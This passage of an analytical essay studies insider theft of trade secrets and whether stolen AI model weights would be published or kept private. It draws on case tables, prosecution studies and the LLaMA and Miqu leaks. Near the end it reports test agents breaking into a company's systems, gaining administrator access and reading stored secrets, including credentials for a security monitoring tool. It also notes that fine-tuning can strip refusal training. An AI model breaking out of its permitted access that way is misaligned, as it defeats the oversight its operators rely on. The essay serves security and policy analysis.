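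| Huawei | Cisco code, details of a T-Mobile robot | Huawei | Its lawyer acknowledged lines of Cisco's code | Used by one recipient (code) | Unknown |
| Levandowski | Waymo design files | Possibly Uber | Similar LiDAR features, provisional finding | Unknown | Download logs, a supplier's stray email |
| Ding | Google AI data-centre documents | None known | Judge found no product built from them | Never used | Tip about his talk in Beijing |
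| Li | Grok secrets (alleged) | Possibly OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Hardware secrets (alleged) | OpenAI (alleged) | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alfozan | Recordings of OpenAI meetings (alleged) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff found a recorder |
| Ghandali, Ghandali and Khosravi | Processor and other secrets (alleged) | Their own devices (alleged) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
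| Williams | Trenchant hacking tools | A Russian broker, then others | He recognised his code at a South Korean broker | Passed on privately | Trenchant learned a foreign broker had part of a product |
| Coruna | iPhone attack kit | At least three groups | Attacks on iPhones | Passed on privately | Researchers caught it in attacks |
| Yandex | Source code for most services | The public | Specialists extracted its ranking factors | Published | The posting |
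| Twitter | Parts of its source code | The public | Unknown | Published | The posting |
| iBoot | iPhone start-up code | A group of friends, then the public | Unknown | Published | The posting |

Four of the 18 cases ended in publication, but that share isn't a reliable estimate for insider thefts in general because of how the cases became known. RC4, Yandex, Twitter and iBoot are well known because the code became public, and most of the others are known because somebody went to court. It also isn't certain that an insider was responsible for RC4 or Coruna, and if Coruna came from Williams, two of the rows describe the same theft.

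The six cases where it is unknown what happened to the stolen secrets are a bigger problem than the four where the secrets were published. Several of the six are recent, and evidence at trial may show what happened to the secrets.

### What the counting studies recorded

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 thefts that led to prosecutions in the United States. At the time of the theft, 65% of the insiders had accepted another job or started a competing company.

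The 48 cases fall into two groups. In 27, the insider acted mostly alone, usually to take material to a new job or a side business. In 21, a leader recruited insiders for a larger plan. About half of these leader-driven cases were meant to build a competing product or win over the victim's clients, and 38% were meant to help a new employer. Two cases (10%) involved a sale to a competitor.

The CERT researchers had assumed that insiders stole for money but found that very few wanted to sell what they took, according to a chapter on InformIT from their later book, *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*. Arrow's paradox may be part of the reason, since buyers can't judge what a secret is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they have less reason to pay.

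Much stolen material may also go unused. In 37% of the 27 cases, the insider had no specific plans for the information and took it in case it became useful. Those thefts stayed private, though nobody used the information.

Moore and colleagues did not report how many insiders published what they stole, and their method would probably have missed some who did. They headed their summary of the crimes "Insider IP Theft for Business Advantage", which doesn't describe someone who posts files online on principle. CERT also treats sabotage as a separate category, so an employee who published code to hurt the company might have been counted there. Moore and colleagues warned that their findings could not be generalised with any confidence.

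*Spotlight On*, a follow-up study by Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), examined 29 thefts from CERT's database. It counted a case only if an organisation outside the United States was meant to benefit, which excluded publication more directly than the earlier study had.

Researchers have studied civil cases less. Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts*, coded 394 written decisions from 1950 to 2008 for 28 features. In over 85% of them, the accused was an employee or business partner of the secret's owner. Their main findings don't cover whether the secrets were published. They noted that many misappropriations never become disputes, many disputes never reach a court, and many lawsuits end without a written decision. Cases involving anonymous leakers are especially likely to be missing from the written decisions,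 because it is hard to sue someone you can't identify.

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) has the fullest information on criminal cases, covering 190 cases and 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020. Prosecutors said that 46% of the defendants had stolen to benefit someone in China and 42% to benefit someone in the United States. The study was about race, and its findings don't show whether the secrets became public. Neither do the available figures from Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, which sampled 136 cases from 1997 to 2015. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* describes a larger collection of 253 cases up to 2021, also assembled to study the treatment of defendants.

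The most useful recent count is in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), which found 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal business secrets from American companies, including break-ins by hackers. In 126 of them, the thief delivered the information to a beneficiary; the other 38 failed. In one of the failures, police arrested a technical director at the paint company Valspar before he could take the files to a new job in Shanghai.

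Kao and Tadepalli recorded whether the stolen information reached someone, but the details they list don't include whether the recipient used it, passed it on or published it. They could identify a publicly traded company as the suspect in just 27 cases, partly because many thieves meant to found a start-up or supply a small firm.

| Study | Sample | Period | Did it report publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
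| Moore and colleagues | 48 prosecuted insider thefts | Published 2011 | No |
| Collins and colleagues | 29 insider thefts with a foreign beneficiary | Published 2013 | No, and the criteria worked against it |
| Snyder and colleagues | 394 federal civil decisions | 1950–2008 | Not in the main findings |
| Kim | 190 criminal cases | 1996–2020 | No |
| Stanford SCCEI | 253 criminal cases | 1996–2021 | No figure in its summary |
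| Kao and Tadepalli | 164 attempts, including hacking | 1995–2024 | Not among the details listed |

Several of these samples overlap, so adding them would count some thefts more than once. Rivera and Masarek (2026) report in *Beyond the Headline Trends* that trade secret claims in federal district courts reached new highs in 2025. That gives researchers many new cases to study, but someone would still have to go through them and record what happened to the material.

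### Why prosecutions favour private use

Many leakers fall outside § 1832, the main criminal law on trade secret theft. Prosecutors can't use it against a person who doesn't intend anyone to gain economically, according to the Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, part of an archived manual. Section 1831 rarely covers these leakers either, because it requires a link to a foreign government. For example, an employee who posts source code out of spite will often fall under neither section.

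Nearly all the prosecutions involve § 1832. Of the 276 defendants in Kim's study, 265 faced a charge under it, including 20 who were also charged under § 1831. A sample drawn from these prosecutions will naturally include many people who wanted to use a secret in business.

Insider thefts don't always stay private. In 2002 Igor Serebryany, a student, was working for a copying service hired by lawyers for the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. He copied hundreds of secret documents about the company's newest access card, which controls the channels a customer can watch. That October the documents began to appear on underground websites, according to CBS News' *Teen Admits Pirating Anti-Piracy Tech*. A prosecutor said that Serebryany had wanted hackers to have them.

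Prosecutors charged Serebryany under the Economic Espionage Act anyway, and he pleaded guilty in April 2003. His sentence was five years' probation, including six months of home detention, and $146,085 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to ‘Smart Card’ Technology* (2003). Economic benefit was probably easier to argue here than with most leaks, because the documents could help people watch television without paying. It would be much harder to argue if someone published a search engine's code to make a political point.

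Prosecutors can also choose a different law. Alfozan, who isn't accused of publishing anything, is charged with intercepting oral communications, so a count of Economic Espionage Act cases would leave him out. The count would also miss a leaker charged with, for instance, unauthorised computer access.

Other leakers are never identified. No prosecution is known for the RC4, Yandex, Twitter or iBoot leaks. A company that finds its code online can ask the website to remove it, but may be unable to find out who posted it. An engineer who takes files to a competitor is much easier to identify because the competitor employs them.

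### How owners find out

Public leaks are much easier to detect than private use. The owner doesn't have to suspect anyone or get inside a rival's building, since customers, journalists and security researchers can all see the posted files. (Even then, it may take months, as it apparently did at Twitter.)

Owners often discover private use only when they happen to come across the recipient. AMSC found out because its technicians were working on Sinovel's turbine, and Waymo found out through a supplier it shared with Uber. CERT describes similar cases. In one, a large technology company learned of the theft only when it saw a former employee selling a very similar product at a trade show.

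Collins and colleagues describe another case, in which a senior engineer sold a manufacturer's secrets to a foreign company for more than five years and received over $150,000. The manufacturer discovered the theft when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company. If that person had applied elsewhere, the arrangement might have continued.

Technical monitoring has a mixed record. The route to discovery is known for 11 of the 18 cases above. Four came to light through postings, and in none of the other seven is an automatic alert known to have exposed the whole theft by itself. Google noticed some of Ding's uploads but closed its investigation, and Waymo's logs became useful only after several employees had left in a way that looked suspicious. Prosecutors allege that OpenAI security personnel found a second recorder in an unattended bag, along with Alfozan's wallet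 and identification, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

Employees in non-technical jobs discovered the theft in 72% of the CERT cases where Moore and colleagues could identify who discovered it. Customers, informants and the sudden appearance of a new competitor also exposed thefts. Monitoring sometimes detects them too. InformIT mentions a company whose routine check of web traffic revealed that a departing employee had sent source code to a foreign server four times. But most of the insiders had permission to open what they took, and they usually took it during working hours, so the theft looked much like their normal work.

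A victim may notice the damage without knowing the cause. Kao and Tadepalli estimate that a company's revenue falls by about 40% within five years of successful espionage, compared with other firms in its industry. They found no such fall after failed attempts. Managers would notice a fall that large, but they could easily blame it on a competitor's lower prices, especially when the stolen technology made those prices possible. The estimate comes only from detected and reported thefts, and undetected ones may be quite different.

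### What 20 cases without a leak can establish

Twenty comparable thefts are too few to show that publication almost never happens, even if a researcher establishes what happened in each and finds that none ended in publication.

If a proportion *p* of all such thefts become public, and the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 20 does is (1 − *p*)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

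(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14%.

The true publication rate could be as high as one theft in seven, and a researcher would still have a 5% chance of seeing no publications. Lowering this upper bound to 5% would take 59 cases without a publication, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

Cases with unknown fates don't count towards these totals. If the fate of five of the 20 were unknown, only 15 would be left and the bound would rise to about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of all thefts, which prosecuted cases certainly aren't. A thousand prosecutions without a publication would give a very low bound, but only for thefts that lead to prosecution.

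### How the same thefts can look mostly public or mostly private

Both biases appear in an imaginary set of 100 thefts, of which 20 end in publication and 80 stay private. Owners detect all 20 publications but only 20 of the private thefts. Prosecutors then bring cases over one of the publications and 10 of the private thefts.

| | Published | Private | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts | 20 | 80 | 20% |
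| Thefts that owners detect | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Thefts that lead to prosecution | 1 | 10 | 9% |

One in five insider thefts becomes public. Researchers who counted correctly would still put the share at half if they studied detected thefts, or at one in 11 if they studied court records.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely one kind of theft is to enter the sample than the other:

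odds of publication in the sample = true odds × (chance that a published theft enters ÷ chance that a private theft enters)

The true odds that a theft here was published are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A published theft is four times as likely as a private one to be detected, so the odds among detected thefts are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%. But a published theft is only 0.4 times as likely to be prosecuted (5% against 12.5%), so the odds among prosecuted thefts are 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, or 9%.

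With real thefts, a researcher can count the cases in the sample but doesn't know either of the chances on the right. The chance of detecting a private theft is harder to estimate, because that requires knowing about thefts nobody has noticed. The result also depends heavily on it. If owners detected one private theft in 20 instead of one in four, they would find four private thefts alongside the 20 publications, and 83% of the thefts they knew about would be public.

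## Would stolen model weights stay private too?

Stolen model weights would probably stay private if a rival company or a government had them, because either would gain more from using the model than from giving it away. People with nothing to sell are less predictable. Weights that a company had shared with selected users have become public at least twice. Meta's LLaMA appeared on an internet forum in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed Miqu, leaked in 2024. A theft that stayed private could go unnoticed for years, so these two leaks are poor evidence of what usually happens.

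### How weights differ from code and documents

Weights are closer to a finished product than source code or design documents are. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) to run the model. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

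| | Model weights | Source code | Design documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they work without the owner's staff? | Usually | Sometimes, but an engineer who knows the code helps greatly | Rarely |
| Hardware needed | A laptop for small models, many specialised chips for the largest | Whatever the program runs on, such as a turbine | Often a factory or data centre |
| Loss of value | Fast | Often slow | Often slow |
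| Ease of copying | Easy once outside, but the files are very large | Easy | Easy, and people can also photograph or remember them |
| Can the owner recognise a copy in use? | Rarely, without access to the suspect model | Sometimes, from the product | Rarely |

Sinovel needed Karabasevic at a wind farm to clear error messages before it could use AMSC's code, but people who downloaded LLaMA ran it without Meta's help. Weights, like compiled software, are very hard to read, but a recipient can still change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples).

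Running a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND put the computing cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which at that rate would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and a company or government is much more likely to have them than an employee with a copy at home.

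Weights lose value quickly because better models keep appearing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models, whose weights companies keep to themselves, were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. RAND's follow-up study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a stolen model would take about a third of the original computing power after a year and an eighth after two. By contrast, Motorola's files still shaped Hytera's radios 17 years after engineers took them.

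Size is the only thing that makes weights easier to guard. The largest models take up terabytes, and one terabyte is about a hundred times what Levandowski downloaded from Waymo. Nobody can memorize that much data, or paste it into a notes app as Ding did with Google's documents. But size protects less than it seems to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression could make a theft over a network much faster.

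Recognising a stolen model is difficult if the thief keeps it on their own computers. The owner can question a suspicious chatbot, but similar answers might only mean that it was trained on the original's answers, which is called distillation. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a stronger test for image-generating models. It uses evidence the owner has kept secret to compare the suspect model with the owner's and with unrelated public ones. The test is designed to work on models that a thief has altered, but it requires the suspect model's weights. A court could order a company to hand them over, as Hytera had to hand over its code, but a foreign intelligence agency would not comply with such an order.

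Owners can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern that identifies a copy. Brown and colleagues found that watermarking is effective and takes few resources, but it helps only when the owner can examine the copy.

### The closest earlier cases

The hacking tools that Peter Williams took from Trenchant are probably the best comparison to stolen model weights. They were expensive to develop, worked for whoever bought them, and would lose most of their value within a few years. Governments wanted them for much the same reasons they might want a model that is good at hacking.

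A stolen model would be even harder to detect than those tools, though. An exploit has to reach the victim's device, which is how researchers caught the Coruna kit. Weights can stay on the thief's server, with only the model's answers leaving it. Apple could fix the flaws that Coruna used, but a model's owner can't make a stolen copy stop working.

RC4 resembles weights in another way, because anyone with the code could use it. Sinovel's case is a partial match, because the finished software ran in its turbines, but only after an insider had adapted it. The Motorola, Waymo and Google files are much less similar, since a recipient would have needed skilled engineers, and often years, to turn them into a product. Those cases are better guides to the theft of research methods than to the theft of a model.

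### Why a rival or a government would keep quiet

Someone who holds stolen weights has the same commercial reason to keep them private as with any other trade secret, and releasing them carries the same risk of giving the owner evidence for a lawsuit. The US sanctions on the Russian broker that bought Williams's tools suggest that the penalties could go beyond damages.

Thieves have another reason to keep stolen models private. Models become outdated quickly, so continuing access to the owner's systems may be worth more than any one file, and publishing a stolen model would put that access at risk.

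Governments have usually kept quiet about what they steal. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew about. This supports the argument that stolen weights would stay private better than any of the court cases does, although the experts were describing hacking in general and could give few details.

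However, keeping a stolen model secret becomes less valuable over time. If the model's value fell as fast as the computing power needed to match it, it would lose almost two-thirds of its value in a year. Thieves would then have little to lose or gain by releasing it, so most would probably delete the file and steal a newer one.

### Who might publish them

A company that gives its own models away might want its rival's models to be free too. Open release already suits some developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish weights. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, includes a letter in which two US senators wrote that Meta's chief AI scientist had said open models were key to the company's commercial success. Posting a competitor's weights unchanged would be reckless. It would be more tempting to fine-tune them and release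 them under a new name, which would make the weights public without revealing the theft.

An extortionist could threaten to release a model that its owner considered too dangerous to release. The owner would have to worry about harm to the public as well as lost sales. But the threat gets weaker as the model ages, and the extortionist would earn no more by carrying it out than with any other secret.

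An insider might also publish weights for ideological reasons. Some people in AI believe that powerful models should belong to everyone, and an employee who agrees might see a leak as a public service. But RAND warned that spies can exploit such beliefs by pretending to share them, so the thief's motive doesn't reliably predict where the weights end up. An employee who wants more openness could hand weights to a supposed campaigner who works for a government, which would have good reason to keep them private.

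Finally, some people may take weights they have no way to profit from. Williams had to find a broker, negotiate contracts and support his tools for months to make money from them, but anyone with a copy of a model and an internet connection can publish it. An employee who can't afford the hardware to run a large model may get more satisfaction from watching others run it than from keeping the file.

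### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta began taking applications for LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Approved researchers could download the weights under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the whole set. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind available to the public.

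Users soon put copies of Meta's LLaMA models on other sites. Meta asked the sites to remove them, calling them unauthorised and a breach of copyright, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. But people had already adapted the models to ordinary hardware. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia chip, and a computer scientist who ran a smaller one on a MacBook.

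Whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA model probably had approved access. Al-Sibai inferred this in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan* because Meta had intended the model only for researchers and governments. The inference is reasonable, but nobody is known to have confirmed it. Meta said that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, so the leaker may have been an outsider who filled in the form convincingly. One 4chan user who turned LLaMA into a chatbot said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

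The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, and why Meta hadn't kept the files on its own computers and let researchers use the model through an online service. Meta defended its approach and released later Llama models with open weights, so the leaked weights cannot have been a secret that it badly wanted to keep.

The Miqu case is less uncertain. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the weights of an unknown model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did nearly as well as GPT-4 on one test. Users suspected it came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

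Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said, according to VentureBeat, that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. The copy was watermarked, and it was also quantised, which means shrunk by storing its numbers less precisely. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider attribution, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face take the model down.

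These leaks contradict the idea that insiders always keep what they take private, but they fit the narrower claim that people keep secrets they can profit from. A researcher with LLaMA couldn't lawfully sell anything built on it. Mistral's customer may well have had a commercial interest in keeping its early access exclusive, but the employee who leaked the model apparently didn't share it.

Both companies had also sent the files to outsiders. Developers of closed models normally keep the weights on servers they control and give customers only the model's answers, which leaves far fewer people able to leak a copy. LLaMA and Miqu are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company shares its weights widely than to what one of its own engineers would do with a stolen model.

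### What RAND found about insiders

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It sorted attackers by what they could do:

| Category | Typical attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
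| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations |

RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against each takes similar investment, not because they behave alike. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND warned that a company protected only against the first two categories would remain exposed to insiders.

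Its main advice was to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and make staff use them through software that prevents copying. This should work better for weights than for documents, because most employees need to use a model but never need the file. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

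The categories can overlap, since a government can recruit an employee instead of hacking a server. RAND described bribery, threats and planting candidates in sensitive jobs. It listed the Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin as a planted candidate, but she is a poor example because the trial judge made no finding that she meant to show Motorola's documents to anyone. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, is a much better example of how an insider's beliefs can serve a foreign state. Cuba recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America.

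RAND studied how to prevent theft and did not cover planning for the aftermath. Its work is useful evidence on who could steal weights, but not on whether the thieves would publish them.

### Later research, promises and incidents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing LLaMA and Miqu. Both statements can be true if theft means taking files without permission to have them, because the apparent leakers had been given the files. Both cover only known cases.

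Some developers have committed to protecting weights from insiders and crime syndicates, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promised to follow RAND's recommendations once its models became proficient in certain dangerous areas. The developer said the measures would make theft "extremely difficult" for attackers other than states, and eventually for states too. The reviewers gave it 0% for setting measurable targets for containment. Such a promise is hard to check, and a theft before the model reached the threshold would not break it.

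Research methods may be harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explained that methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. If a company secures its weights but leaves its methods exposed, spies may target the methods instead.

Two incidents in 2026 exposed security weaknesses, though neither involved a known theft of weights. In one, Anthropic investigated a report in April that members of a private online forum were using Mythos, a model it had restricted to about 40 technology companies because of its hacking ability. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reported that the group got in through a system for outside vendors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*,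 wrote that the group had reportedly guessed where the model was.

The group had access to the model but no copy of it, so they couldn't have posted the weights, but their behaviour is still informative. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that they used Mythos regularly from the day Anthropic announced it, though not for hacking. They had no obvious business to protect, but attracting attention would have ended their access. Someone eventually gave screenshots and a live demonstration to the news agency Bloomberg.

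The other incident involved AI agents instead of people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the company's internal systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. The agents are not known to have taken any weights, but stolen credentials can help an intruder reach them. Limiting how many employees have access does little to stop an agent that breaks in on its own.

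### Why private possession can still do harm

A government or company with stolen weights can use the model without the limits its developer placed on it. Some of those limits are filters and account checks on the developer's service, which don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and a thief can undo much of that training by fine-tuning. The developer can't see what the thief asks the model, cut off access or recall the file.

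A hostile intelligence agency could use a stolen model to find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations. The developer would see no suspicious requests, because none would pass through its service. The victims might notice a break-in but could not tell that a particular American model had been used in planning it. After a public leak, researchers can at least examine the model, warn likely targets and look for ways to detect its misuse, but defenders get no such warning when a stolen model stays private.

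The owner might also make bad decisions because it still believes it has a lead. It could spend months on safety tests, or a government could agree to slow development, because they think no adversary has a comparable model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and make races between countries worse. An estimate of years looks too high for one stolen model, since open models trail by less than a year, but repeated thefts could have that effect. A theft can make a race worse only if the owner's side knows or suspects it happened, so an undetected theft would instead leave the owner complacent.

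How much harm a stolen model adds depends on what its new holder could already do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Stealing the closed model would have added little in that area. A model with hacking skills that no public model can match would be much more valuable to steal.

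Publication would still be more dangerous in some cases. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it to everyone would be far worse than letting one more government have it, especially one that already employs weapons scientists. For espionage, military planning or AI research, a capable state working in secret may be the greater worry, because it has the staff and computing power to use the model at scale. A private copy can also become public later, and sharing it raises that risk.
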